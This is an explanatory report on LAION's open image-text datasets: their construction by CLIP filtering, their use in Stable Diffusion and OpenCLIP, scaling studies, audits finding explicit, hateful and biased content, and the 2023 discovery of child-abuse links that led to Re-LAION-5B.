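# LAION's influence on open multimodal AI and the debate over dataset accountability

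## How did LAION build its datasets, and what did it document?

LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) is a German non-profit, founded by volunteers in 2021, that publishes datasets, models and software for machine-learning research. Its best-known releases, LAION-400M (2021) and LAION-5B (2022), are collections of links to captioned images on the web. Each was the largest freely downloadable collection of its kind when it was released. Developers trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on them. Other people made and posted the linked images and often appear in them, so the collections also became a central case in the dispute over what dataset makers owe the public.

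LAION's founders met on a Discord server for AI enthusiasts. In January 2021, OpenAI had presented DALL-E, which draws images from a written description, and CLIP, which scores how well a text fits an image. OpenAI released CLIP but withheld the 400 million image-text pairs used to train it. Christoph Schuhmann, a high school teacher in Hamburg, feared that one, two or three companies would end up controlling the technology, according to Gulf News' *The future of AI relies on a high school teacher's free database*. His co-founder Jenia Jitsev, a scientist at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, argued in Helmholtz's *Artificial Intelligence for All!* (2023) that outsiders cannot reproduce or check a model when they cannot see its data.

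The group collected 3 million image-text pairs within a few weeks and 400 million within three months, on very little money. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, made a one-off donation in 2021. Then Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, joined the group's chat and offered to pay for computing, starting with processor time worth about $9,000 or $10,000. He was planning an AI business, Stability AI, and wanted LAION's data for its product. In *LAION-5B*, which announced the dataset of that name, Beaumont (2022) thanked Hugging Face, Stability AI and Doodlebot for sponsoring computing resources.

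### From web page to image-text pair

LAION took its raw material from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived public web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot roughly every month. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how LAION's scripts searched Common Crawl's metadata files and extracted every image tag that had alt text, the description that a screen reader reads aloud to a blind visitor. Each tag provided a link and a caption. LAION then used Google's language detector, CLD3, to sort the captions into English, other languages, and texts with no clear language.

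About 300 small rented machines then fetched the images, each processing 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. LAION shuffled the links so that no single website received too many requests at once. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) reports that LAION learned to do this during the earlier LAION-400M crawl, when websites' protective software raised abuse alerts. The scripts discarded captions shorter than five characters, image files smaller than 5 kilobytes, oversized files and duplicate links.

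The decisive cut came next. CLIP contains two neural networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the version LAION used. OpenAI had trained the two networks together so that an image and its own caption would give vectors pointing in similar directions. LAION measured the agreement by cosine similarity. For an image vector u and a text vector v:

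similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The denominator divides by their lengths, so only their direction affects the result. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. LAION dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28. For pairs not classified as English, it used a multilingual version of CLIP and a threshold of 0.26.

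As a simplified example, suppose each vector has three numbers. A photograph of a dog in the snow becomes u = (1, 2, 2), and its alt text, "dog running in the snow", becomes v = (3, 0, 0). Both vectors have length 3, so their similarity is (3 + 0 + 0) / 9 = 0.33, and LAION would keep the pair. If a pet shop posted the same photograph with the alt text "free delivery on all orders", and that text became (1, 2, −2), the similarity would be (1 + 4 − 4) / 9 = 0.11, and LAION would discard the pair regardless of the photograph's quality.

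This filter removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates. What remained was LAION-5B, released on 31 March 2022 with 5.85 billion pairs in three parts:

| Part of LAION-5B | Pairs | Minimum similarity | Share with an unsafe score above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (LAION-2B-en) | 2.32 billion | 0.28 | 2.9% |
| Over 100 other languages | 2.26 billion | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| No clear language, often names of products or places | 1.27 billion | 0.26 | 3% |

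Its predecessor, LAION-400M, contained 413 million pairs (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021). The method was much the same, but used only English captions and a stricter threshold of 0.3.

LAION-5B contains fewer different pictures than image-text pairs. LAION looked for duplicates by comparing links, so a picture posted at two addresses could enter twice. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicates.

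### The unsafe score

The last column of the table is based on a second automatic judgement, the unsafe score that LAION published for every image. The score is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely the image is to be sexually explicit. A small classifier calculates it from the image's CLIP vector. LAION tried to remove illegal material but left other offensive images in, with their scores, so that researchers could study them and users could choose their own cut-off.

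Beaumont reported that the classifier was right on 96% of a balanced test set of 3,000 hand-labelled images. With about 180 million pairs flagged, a 4% miss rate would leave more than 7 million unsafe images in the dataset with a low score. The true miss rate could be higher or lower, because the accuracy figure combines misses and false alarms. In the *Appendix (LAION-5B)*, LAION reports separate rates of roughly 3.5% for misses and 8% for false alarms, but these are for an earlier classifier that it later replaced.

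The tags in LAION-400M were cruder. Schuhmann reported that the team checked 3,456 pairs by hand and found 12 explicit images. The automatic tag had missed eight of them and flagged 73 harmless images. He considered these errors tolerable because explicit images were under 1% of the total.

### Links instead of images

LAION released its results as tables. Each row gave one pair's link, caption, image width and height, similarity, unsafe score and an estimate of whether the image carries a watermark. LAION did not release the images. It had downloaded them all to score them, and it kept a 10-terabyte copy of the LAION-400M images for internal use, but users had to download their own "due to licensing issues", in Schuhmann's words. LAION supplied a free tool, img2dataset, which could download all of LAION-5B in a week on ten machines.

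Everyone who trains on LAION-5B uses a separate copy of the images, downloaded from the dataset's links, and copies made on different dates may differ. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) notes that the owner of a web address can delete or replace the image there. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found that about 10% of the links it tried were already dead. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports a crawl that retrieved 76.1% of the links it tried from DataComp, a later dataset built in a similar way with help from some of LAION-5B's makers.

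Dead links hinder the research that LAION wanted to enable. *CountCLIP* (2024), which tried to repeat an experiment in teaching CLIP to count, called the dead links in LAION-400M a major bottleneck. At least 30 of the 540 images in the experiment's benchmark had also disappeared. The original researchers still had the files, but company policy forbade sharing them. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) warns of another risk, that attackers could poison a training set by replacing the linked images with their own.

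LAION presented the links as a safeguard. If a person gets a website to delete a picture, it said, the picture also drops out of LAION-5B automatically. That is true for future downloads, but copies that users have already made remain, and the caption stays in the table. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of DataComp's unfiltered pool, found that captions mentioning invoices, credit cards and social security numbers were still readable after the images had gone.

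### The datasheet

LAION documented LAION-5B in a datasheet, a standard set of questions about a dataset that its makers answer in writing. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) introduced the format, with questions that follow a dataset's life from motivation, composition and collection to uses, distribution and maintenance. It recommends that makers read the questions before collecting any data, while a difficult question can still change their plans.

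LAION's datasheet has 59 numbered questions and is better than most. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) surveys public datasets and finds that their makers typically explain what the data are for but not how they collected and processed them. LAION gave its thresholds, the CLIP models it used, the dates of filtering (September 2021 to January 2022) and links to its code. It also openly acknowledged that nobody had notified the people in the pictures, that the data include sexually explicit, racist and abusive material, and that someone with a large collection of faces could identify individuals. LAION said it could not promise that the links would last and would not keep an archive.

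Other answers in the datasheet are careless. LAION wrote that it had done no preprocessing, although elsewhere in the document it describes a preprocessing script and the CLIP filter. The answer on funding omits Doodlebot. More seriously, LAION answered several questions about what the dataset contains by reasoning from where the data came from. For example, it wrote that it was "possible" that websites had publicly hosted confidential data, but it did not try to determine whether or how often this had happened.

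LAION's main protection against misuse was a warning. It called the dataset "uncurated", which is fair if it means that no person had reviewed the entries, although a filter had removed nine in ten candidates. It said the dataset was for research only and wrote that putting models into production with the data as they stood would be "neither safe nor responsible". It also ruled out military use, surveillance and decisions about people. These conditions were not binding. LAION distributed the tables under the Creative Commons licence CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use and which, Beaumont noted, "poses no particular restriction". One of the sponsors, Stability AI, was building a business on the data.

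### What the scores let in

*Models All The Way Down*, an investigation by Buschek and Thorp, is the fullest attempt to use LAION's own files to find out what its data contains. They carried it out for Knowing Machines, a research project on how people train machine-learning systems. They calculated that looking at every image for one second would take 781 years of full-time work, so they analysed the published scores, links and captions instead.

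They reported that about 16% of LAION-5B, or 937,489,831 pairs, scored within 0.01 of the minimum for inclusion. A threshold 0.01 higher would have excluded all of them.

It is unclear why LAION set the threshold where it did. Buschek and Thorp write that LAION trained a model on sample data and compared the results on standard benchmarks. Beaumont writes that LAION chose the thresholds by having people inspect test results, but does not say how many pairs they inspected. For LAION-400M, Schuhmann wrote that 0.28 and 0.29 had "also seemed okay in many cases" before the team settled on 0.3. Beaumont's and Schuhmann's first-hand accounts deserve more weight, and they describe a rough judgement by eye. Nothing suggests that the judgement was bad, but by Buschek and Thorp's count, a difference that the team could barely see in its samples determined whether hundreds of millions of pairs were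 included.

The highest scores also went mostly to pictures containing words that the alt text repeats. A slide with its title as alt text scores very high, and SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations, accounts for 72 million pairs. Pinterest supplied nearly 155 million and the shopping platform Shopify 140 million. Shop owners often write alt text to rank well in search engines, so LAION-5B reflects sellers' efforts to do this at least as much as how a person would describe the picture. The language labels are also unreliable. CLD3 classified 34 million captions as Luxembourgish, a language with about 300,000 speakers, but most of those that Buschek and Thorp looked at were in English or some other language.

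LAION selected images by using CLIP to measure how well each one matched its caption, whatever the subject. An accurately captioned medical photograph can pass as easily as an accurately captioned photograph of a teapot. Buschek and Thorp go too far when they write that what the images contain plays no role in the selection, because CLIP does respond to what is in an image. But the matching rule didn't limit the subjects, which depended on what was on the web, so LAION could publish its whole procedure and still not know what it had collected. LAION acknowledged in its appendix that CLIP brings biases of its own, which are hard to assess because OpenAI never released the training data.

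Spot checks were too small to reliably find rare material. Something that occurs once in a million pairs would occur about 400 times in LAION-400M, yet a random sample of 3,456 pairs, the size of LAION's hand check, would have about a 1 in 290 chance of including even one case. Schuhmann told reporters in 2023 that he had not reviewed the data in great depth. Finding rare material takes a targeted search, which LAION made possible by providing the full list of links and captions and a public page where anyone could type in a phrase and see matching images. Buschek and Thorp, though critical, credit the open release with making their investigation possible.

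## What did open models and research gain from LAION's data?

The open release that let Buschek and Thorp examine LAION-5B also let people outside the large AI companies train on it, when they had previously had little public data to use. The largest earlier public collection that Schuhmann and colleagues list, YFCC100M, had about 100 million images from Flickr, some with captions unrelated to the picture. OpenAI had a private collection of 400 million image-text pairs, and Google had private collections of 1.8 billion and 6.6 billion. LAION's datasets were the first public ones in that range.

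### Image generators and vision-language models

The best-known model trained on LAION's data is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download and run. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, written by two of the model's developers, lists the training data for the first four versions. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* and the notes to a converted copy, *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base*, list it for versions 2.0 and 2.1. The table shows the 512-pixel models.

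| Version | LAION data | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | LAION-2B-en, then 170 million high-resolution images from LAION-5B | 237,000, then 194,000 |
| 1.2, continuing from 1.1 | Images from LAION-2B-en with an aesthetic score above 5 and probably no watermark | 515,000 |
| 1.3, continuing from 1.2 | As for 1.2 | 195,000 |
| 1.4, continuing from 1.2 | A similar selection, "laion-aesthetics v2 5+" | 225,000 |
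| 2.0, from scratch | Images from LAION-5B with an aesthetic score of at least 4.5, filtered at an unsafe score of 0.1 | 550,000, then 850,000 |
| 2.1, continuing from 2.0 | As for 2.0, but filtered at an unsafe score of 0.98 | 220,000 |

The aesthetic score is another automatic estimate, this one of how good an image looks. Version 1.4 received nearly two thirds of its training on images that the developers had picked by this score. The opening stage of version 1.1, at 2,048 images per step, went through about 485 million images, roughly a fifth of LAION-2B-en. The developers needed LAION's volume mainly so that plenty of images would remain after strict selection.

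CompVis warned in its model card that LAION-5B contains adult material and is "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms". The developers had not removed duplicate images from the dataset, and they observed that the model had memorised some of them.

Companies that kept their models closed could use the data too. Google trained Imagen, its 2022 image generator, on LAION-400M alongside private data. Schuhmann and colleagues report that Imagen outperformed OpenAI's DALL-E 2 on a standard measure of image quality, but Google released neither the model nor the private data.

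Other developers used LAION data for models that produce text from images. Schuhmann and colleagues name BLIP, which writes captions, and MAGMA, which answers questions about images and had the best results at the time on one test of that task. *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026) adds Microsoft's KOSMOS-1.

### Repeating OpenAI's experiment

With LAION's data, outsiders could test how much CLIP owed to the pairs that OpenAI had withheld. LAION's researchers trained the same kinds of network with OpenCLIP, an open-source program, and compared them with OpenAI's originals on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories of picture. The models had not trained on ImageNet's labelled examples. For each category, the researchers turned a few phrases naming it into a vector, and the model assigned every test image to the category with the highest cosine similarity. Schuhmann and colleagues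 report these accuracies:

| Image network | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenCLIP on LAION-400M | OpenCLIP on LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (smallest) | 63.3% | 62.9% | 65.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.3% | 67.0% | not trained |
| ViT-L/14 (largest) | 75.6% | 72.8% | 75.2% |

This was close enough to show that OpenAI's result did not depend on anything OpenAI had kept secret. But OpenAI's data were better, pair for pair, since the largest network needed nearly six times as many LAION pairs to come within half a point of OpenAI's score. It was also 3.5 points behind on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that paid workers took in their own homes, although it was 3.7 points ahead on sketches. OpenCLIP was not fully independent of OpenAI either, because LAION had used OpenAI's smallest CLIP model to choose the pairs.

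Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, asked how performance grows with scale. They trained networks of five sizes on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs, for 3, 13 or 34 billion samples (a sample is one viewing of one pair, so a long run repeats the data many times). They could not afford every combination for the two largest networks. They then fitted a power law to the best results:

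E = β × C^α

E is the error rate, C is the computing power used for training, and β and α are constants that the researchers estimate from the results. Because α is negative, the error falls as C grows, and it falls faster when α is more negative.

For ImageNet, α was −0.11 for the LAION-trained models and −0.16 for OpenAI's, so ten times as much computing would cut the error by about 22% and 31%, respectively. The LAION-trained models gained more from added computing on retrieval, where the model has to find the image that belongs to a caption. On the COCO test set, their α was −0.08, against −0.05 for OpenAI's, which means cuts of about 17% and 11%. The LAION-trained ViT-L/14 also put the right COCO image among its first five guesses 71.1% of the time, against 61.1% for OpenAI's network of the same size.

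Cherti and colleagues suspected that the training data explained the difference between their models and OpenAI's. The networks were identical and the training recipes nearly identical. The recipes differed mainly in the number of image-caption pairs processed at once, and varying that number changed accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5%. They suggested that LAION's CLIP filter produced data well suited to matching images with captions. That is plausible, but OpenAI had released few comparable models, and the study fitted OpenAI's curve to only three.

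Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) strengthened this finding in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*. They used 15 network configurations and 11 training lengths, with little or no repetition of data, and again found OpenAI's data ahead on classification and LAION's on retrieval. The two teams overlap, so this was not an independent replication. It was also not an exact one, because the team used Re-LAION, the 2024 revision, and about 30% of the links were dead, which left 1.4 billion pairs.

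Open data also let Nezhurina and colleagues compare training methods fairly. They tested CLIP against MaMMUT, a variant that also learns to write captions. On each of three open datasets, CLIP did better with small computing budgets and MaMMUT did better with large ones. A researcher who tested only at a small scale would have picked the wrong method for large training runs.

### The datasets that came after

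Later models have surpassed the early OpenCLIP results, partly because others improved on LAION's way of selecting data. DataComp-1B, a set of 1.4 billion pairs, was selected more carefully than LAION's data. A ViT-L/14 network reached 79.2% on ImageNet after training on 12.8 billion DataComp samples, compared with 75.4% after 34 billion samples of LAION-2B-en. Nezhurina and colleagues found that DataComp's advantage was confined to classification, and that Re-LAION was as good or slightly better for retrieval. A third open dataset, DFN, outperformed both on both tasks.

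Meta's researchers moved further from LAION's method. *Meta CLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) rejects the use of an existing "teacher" model as a filter, citing LAION and DFN as examples of this practice. It instead uses metadata to select image-text pairs, so that common subjects do not crowd out rare ones, and applies this approach to the whole web rather than only the English part. Earlier multilingual models had done worse in English than English-only ones, but Meta's multilingual model did 0.8% better on ImageNet than its English-only counterpart. Meta published the code and the model.

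Private collections have grown faster than public ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues put the largest at 100 billion image-text pairs or more.

### Video and audio in 2026

LAION's own recent work has moved to other media. In August 2026 it released LAION-BVD (Big Video Dataset), which began as 1.3 billion video links from Common Crawl. Hochlehnert and colleagues tried to download 130 million of the videos and obtained 80 million, 97% of them from YouTube, with a total length they put at 13.5 million hours. The project's web page, *LAION Big Video Dataset*, by Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, still has an earlier title and abstract, with a figure of 10 million hours for the same videos. The higher figure fits the average video length of 10.1 minutes given in the paper.

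Most of this material has no captions. The team cut 2.4 million of the videos into 55 million clips, 168,000 hours in all, and had a small AI model describe each clip in at most 20 words. The team also captioned 300 million still frames and the sound of 10 million clips.

The results are mixed:

- **Video:** A model trained on 10 million clips averaged 61.3 on tests of recognising actions and matching videos to captions. A model trained on the same number of clips from InternVid, an earlier and more heavily filtered dataset, averaged 58.0. LAION advertises this lead of 3.3 points. It shrinks to 2.1 when both models get a standard improvement that InternVid's makers had used for their published results.
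- **Audio:** The clips did about as well as an older LAION collection, with averages between 43 and 47. Adding AudioSet, a curated dataset, to the older collection raised its averages to about 56.
- **Still frames:** After 300 million samples, a small CLIP model trained on the frames found the right COCO image among its first five guesses 56% of the time, against 46% for one trained on Re-LAION. On ImageNet it managed only 24%, against 44%.

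The captions probably explain most of the weakness on ImageNet. After 128 million samples, models trained on DataComp images scored 40% with the original alt text and 23% with the BVD team's machine-written captions, not far above the 19% for video frames. Alt text, though messy, seems to name things that a short automatic description leaves out.

The team collected data more aggressively than before, using 2,000 virtual servers and a residential proxy network. Such a network routes requests through household internet connections, which makes bulk downloading harder for platforms to block. The team added no safety filter of its own at this stage, reasoning that the platforms moderate their content.

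Access to BVD, however, is tighter than it was for LAION-5B, whose licence allowed commercial use. LAION releases the dataset for non-commercial research only. Research institutions that accept its terms can download the videos themselves, not just links. For one of the audio subsets, *BVD-A-1.7M*, staff review each request by hand, which may take several days.

LAION-Audio-XL followed in November 2026, alongside CLAP2, a family of models that do for sound what CLIP does for images. LAION presents the pair on its *Blog* as the audio counterpart of LAION-5B and OpenCLIP. *LAION-Audio-XL* (Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team collected 1.48 billion recordings from 425 sources, removed duplicates and silent files, and thinned out common kinds of sound. They kept 365 million clips of up to 30 seconds, totalling 1.39 million hours. AI models wrote most of the captions.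 The YouTube material, which made up most of the original collection, came only from videos under Creative Commons licences that permit reuse. The team publishes the audio where the source's licence allows redistribution, and links, captions and metadata for what it crawled.

The largest CLAP2 model scored 53.6% on MAEB-30, a set of 30 audio tasks, against 35.2% for LAION's earlier model, LAION-CLAP. It narrowly beat a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. The average conceals an uneven gain, however, because 18 of the 30 tasks involve speech:

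| Type of task | LAION-CLAP | Largest CLAP2 model |
|---|---|---|
| Speech (18 tasks) | 26.4% | 54.6% |
| Music (6 tasks) | 68.4% | 76.2% |
| Other sounds (6 tasks) | 28.3% | 27.9% |

Speech accounts for more than 90% of the improvement. On other sounds, such as street noise, CLAP2 was no better than its predecessor, and Wijngaard and colleagues found that more computing soon stopped improving results on these sounds.

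CLAP2 also stands out for how much its makers disclose. Wijngaard and colleagues write that its competitors on the MAEB-30 leaderboard build on components with unreleased training data, and that some recent audio models used private collections of more than 100 million hours.

### What would have existed without LAION?

Without LAION, a large open image-text dataset would probably still have appeared, perhaps a year or two later. From January 2021, anyone could build one with Common Crawl's archive and OpenAI's published CLIP model, and LAION showed that this took little money. COYO-700M, which contains 747 million image-text pairs from Common Crawl, came out in 2022. Cherti and colleagues, several of them LAION members, write that LAION's tools made COYO-700M possible. The tools surely saved work, but a well-funded team could have written its own.

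OpenAI and Google did not need LAION's data to build image generators. OpenAI presented DALL-E before LAION had published anything, and Google had billions of image-text pairs of its own.

LAION's contribution to Stable Diffusion is harder to judge. Training the first version took about 150,000 hours of processor time on high-end chips, so whoever paid for that could also have paid for a private crawl, and the resulting model might have been much the same. But a company that had built its own collection would have had little reason to publish it, and companies that owned comparable collections did not publish theirs. Users would then have had a free image generator but no way to find out what it was trained on. Because LAION's data was public, CompVis could point users to LAION's search page to check whether an output copied a training image.

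The scaling study would have been the hardest to replace, because it required data that researchers could divide up, train on repeatedly and share. It also required up to 1,520 graphics processors at once, mostly on a publicly funded supercomputer in Jülich. Few of the people who could download LAION's tables for free had access to similar computing power.

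## What did audits of the datasets find, and how did LAION respond?

Outsiders began searching LAION-400M's tables within weeks of its release. Searching them took far less computing power than training a model on them. Users of the dataset's public search page had complained that harmless queries returned pornography. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) followed up on these complaints with a dataset audit, a systematic examination of what a dataset contains.

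On 12 September 2021 the researchers typed ordinary words such as "aunty", "Asian", "Latina" and "big" into the search page. The results included pornography, scenes of rape and doctored pictures of female celebrities. But the page used CLIP to find matching images, so CLIP's own associations could have caused these results. To check the data directly, the researchers downloaded all 32 metadata files and picked out every caption containing "desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin), "nun" or "Latina". They then counted how many of these image-caption pairs had one of seven terms, such as "porn", "sex" or "hot", in the caption or the link.

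| Word in caption | Captions | Share with one of the seven terms | Share of those that LAION had tagged as explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 34.1% | 1.4% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% | 9.9% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% | 8.6% |

These percentages are rough. A text match on "hot" also catches "photo" and "hotel", which are common in web addresses, while an explicit picture with an innocent caption is not counted. The results do not contradict LAION's estimate that explicit images made up less than 1% of the dataset, since the three words account for only about 25,000 suspect pairs out of 414 million. The problem was that such material clustered heavily around words for certain women. LAION's tags offered little protection, as its own hand check had suggested.

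The researchers also found inoffensive pictures with abusive captions, which no image filter can catch.

### Hateful captions in the larger dataset

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, examined the captions of LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en to see whether the larger dataset was worse. They took 100,000 captions from each of the files that make up the two datasets, 3.2 million and 12.8 million in all. An open-source program, pysentimiento, estimated the probability that each caption was hateful, aimed at a particular person or group, or aggressive. From these estimates they calculated a Hate Content Rate:

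Hate Content Rate = 100 × (captions scoring above the threshold) / (captions in the sample)

In the main comparison, a caption counted if any of its three probabilities was above 0.5. This was true of 0.298% of captions in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en.

The paper describes this as an increase of nearly 12%, which is relative to the original rate. The absolute difference is less than 0.05 percentage points. The 12% is also a conservative estimate, because the researchers compared the bottom of the larger dataset's 95% confidence interval (0.341%) with the top of the smaller one's (0.304%). The central estimates differ by about 15%.

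The number of such captions grew much more than the rate, mostly because LAION-2B-en is 5.8 times as large as LAION-400M, if the latter is counted as 400 million pairs. The sampled rate was 1.12 times as high in LAION-2B-en, so if the sampled rates hold throughout, it contains about 5.8 × 1.12 = 6.5 times as many of these captions. Birhane and colleagues put the totals at 1.21 to 1.26 million captions in LAION-400M and 7.9 to 8.6 million in LAION-2B-en.

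The difference in rates is too consistent to be chance, but it is weak evidence that dataset size was the cause. Birhane and colleagues compared only two datasets, which also differed in other ways. LAION had set a lower CLIP threshold for the larger one, and the researchers suspected that LAION had also drawn more heavily on lower-quality parts of Common Crawl. This comparison is not enough to support their conclusion that "scale exacerbates hateful content." The program's hatefulness scores are also debatable. It gave 0.902 to one of the paper's examples, a political headline about immigrants and government spending. The researchers asked others to repeat the test with different tools.

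The researchers also checked how well LAION's image filter catches hateful captions. About 6% of images with an unsafe score of at least 0.5 had a caption that was probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the rest. But LAION flagged only 2.9% of LAION-2B-en, so more than half of the hateful captions belong to images that pass the filter. The researchers recommended that dataset makers publish scores for text as well as images.

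### From data to models

In a 2024 study, Birhane and several co-authors tested CLIP models trained on the two datasets. Some large models labelled pictures of Black and Latino men "criminal" more often when trained on the larger dataset, while some smaller models did so less often. Because the change of dataset was the same for both sizes of model, it cannot fully explain the results.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, tried to measure how much the data does explain. They used a copy downloaded in 2022 that had 90.7% of the original pairs. Software found about 200 million people who appeared large enough to classify, in 107.5 million images. Other models labelled each person's perceived gender and race or ethnicity. These labels are partly subjective. Two people who checked 648 images agreed with the software about as often as they agreed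 with each other.

Men made up 42% of the people found and women 35%; the software could not classify the rest as either. The researchers then looked at images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. Among the people in these images, the share perceived as Middle Eastern was about three times its usual level, the share perceived as Black was 51% higher than usual, and the share perceived as White was 22% lower. A caption with a crime word may describe a victim, a police officer or an actor, so the figures don't show how often captions described someone as a criminal. A model trained on these image-caption pairs will still learn the association.

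To see whether models did learn such associations, the researchers took thousands of words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word common enough in the captions, they calculated the share of women among the images that showed only women or only men. They then measured whether CLIP placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, they generated 100 pictures per word and counted the women. Finally, they fitted a straight line that predicts a model's skew from the skew in the data, and calculated how well it fits:

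R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors from the line) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

R² is 1 if the line predicts every word exactly and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average each time. R² was between 0.57 and 0.71 for CLIP, depending on the test photographs, and 0.64 and 0.63 for the two versions of Stable Diffusion.

Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by writing that the data predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias, but R² measures how well the data account for differences between words, not the amount of bias. Suppose that women appear in 40%, 50% and 60% of the training images for three words, and that a model draws women 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. A straight line fits these points perfectly, so R² is 1, yet the model has doubled the skew. The result therefore does not show how far models amplify the bias in their training data. It is also a correlation,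 and properly testing cause would require retraining models on rebalanced data. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions linked the words with people who were not white.

### Thiel's report and the withdrawal

LAION kept its datasets online until December 2023, when *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. David Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the abuse of online services. He mainly used hash matching. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images so that software can recognise those images without anyone looking at them. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained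 on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed no abuse images themselves, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where possible.

Thiel found 3,226 suspected items of child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The validated items are about one in 5.8 million pairs, far too few for a spot check to find. Yet anyone who downloaded all the dataset's images probably made new copies of pictures of real children being abused.

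The true number was probably higher, since dead links and gaps in hash lists both suggest an undercount. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview by Hendrix (2023), Thiel said that about 30% of the links he had checked were already dead, and his "gut feeling" was that the total could be two to five times what he had found.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION told the Associated Press that it had a "zero tolerance policy for illegal content" (Fortune, 2023).

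LAION (2024) also complained angrily that it had first heard of the findings from Bloomberg, one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Researchers who discover a security flaw usually tell the people responsible first, so that they can fix it before it becomes public. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION, but said that he had not meant the report as "some kind of gotcha". His team had reported the links to child protection organisations, which could get the images taken down at the source.

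LAION was right in principle that Stanford should have warned it privately. A warning would have taken little effort, and LAION could have withdrawn the tables sooner. But LAION could hardly claim to be surprised by the problem. 404 Media quotes a 2021 chat message in which Richard Vencu, LAION's lead engineer, wrote that the team had tried to remove illegal links but could not guarantee that it had found them all. In August 2022, someone reported a LAION-5B entry with a disturbing caption to Hugging Face. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and that the team had removed the entry. Thiel began his work after a tip from someone who had been unable to get anyone to act.

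### Re-LAION-5B and its numbers

LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a revised dataset with 2,236 links removed, on 30 August 2024. It found those links by comparing hashes of LAION-5B's images and links with lists from the Canadian Centre, Thiel and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to get them removed.

Thiel had worried that a corrected version would serve as a guide to abuse material, because anyone could compare it with the old one to find the missing links. LAION addressed this by also removing tens of millions of other entries, many of them sexually explicit. Owners of old copies can delete everything absent from the new tables without learning which entries were illegal.

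LAION describes 2,236 as a "strict upper bound" on the links to potential abuse material known to its partners, since many of the links were probably dead. It goes on to say that the figure refutes claims of many thousands. The matches it reports for each list suggest otherwise:

| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
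| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, more than the 2,236 links removed. Some links probably matched more than one list, although LAION does not say so. In that case, the two organisations' lists account for at most 1,147 of the removed links, and at least 1,089 matched only Thiel's list. His list had only a few thousand hashes, but they came from a search of LAION-5B itself. They matched many links that the more than 16 million hashes on the other lists missed.

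Hash lists can identify only material that someone has already found and listed. LAION also used exact hashes, which change completely if someone resizes or re-saves an image. PhotoDNA, the Microsoft tool that Thiel used for much of his search, can recognise slightly altered copies. So 2,236 may be the maximum number of live links to files on those lists, but LAION-5B could contain more abuse material, and the total remains unknown.

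The size of the new dataset, Re-LAION-5B, is also puzzling. LAION released two versions, and says it removed 65 million pairs to make one and 176 million to make the other. Subtracting 176 million from the original 5.85 billion leaves about 5.67 billion, but LAION gives the new total as 5,526,641,167. LAION does not explain in its announcement why nearly 150 million more pairs are missing. There may be a harmless technical reason, but LAION presents Re-LAION-5B as a reference dataset for fully reproducible research, and its users need to know what was cut.

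LAION now recommends that anyone who builds a dataset from the web get hash lists from child protection organisations. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have removed all known abuse images this way while assembling LAION-5B. However, the LAION-BVD team later relied on the platforms' moderation when it collected its videos, even though some of the abuse images in LAION-5B had come from mainstream social media sites. Thiel suspected that many of those images dated from before the sites began scanning uploads, or before their hashes were added to the lists.

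### What cleaning cannot undo

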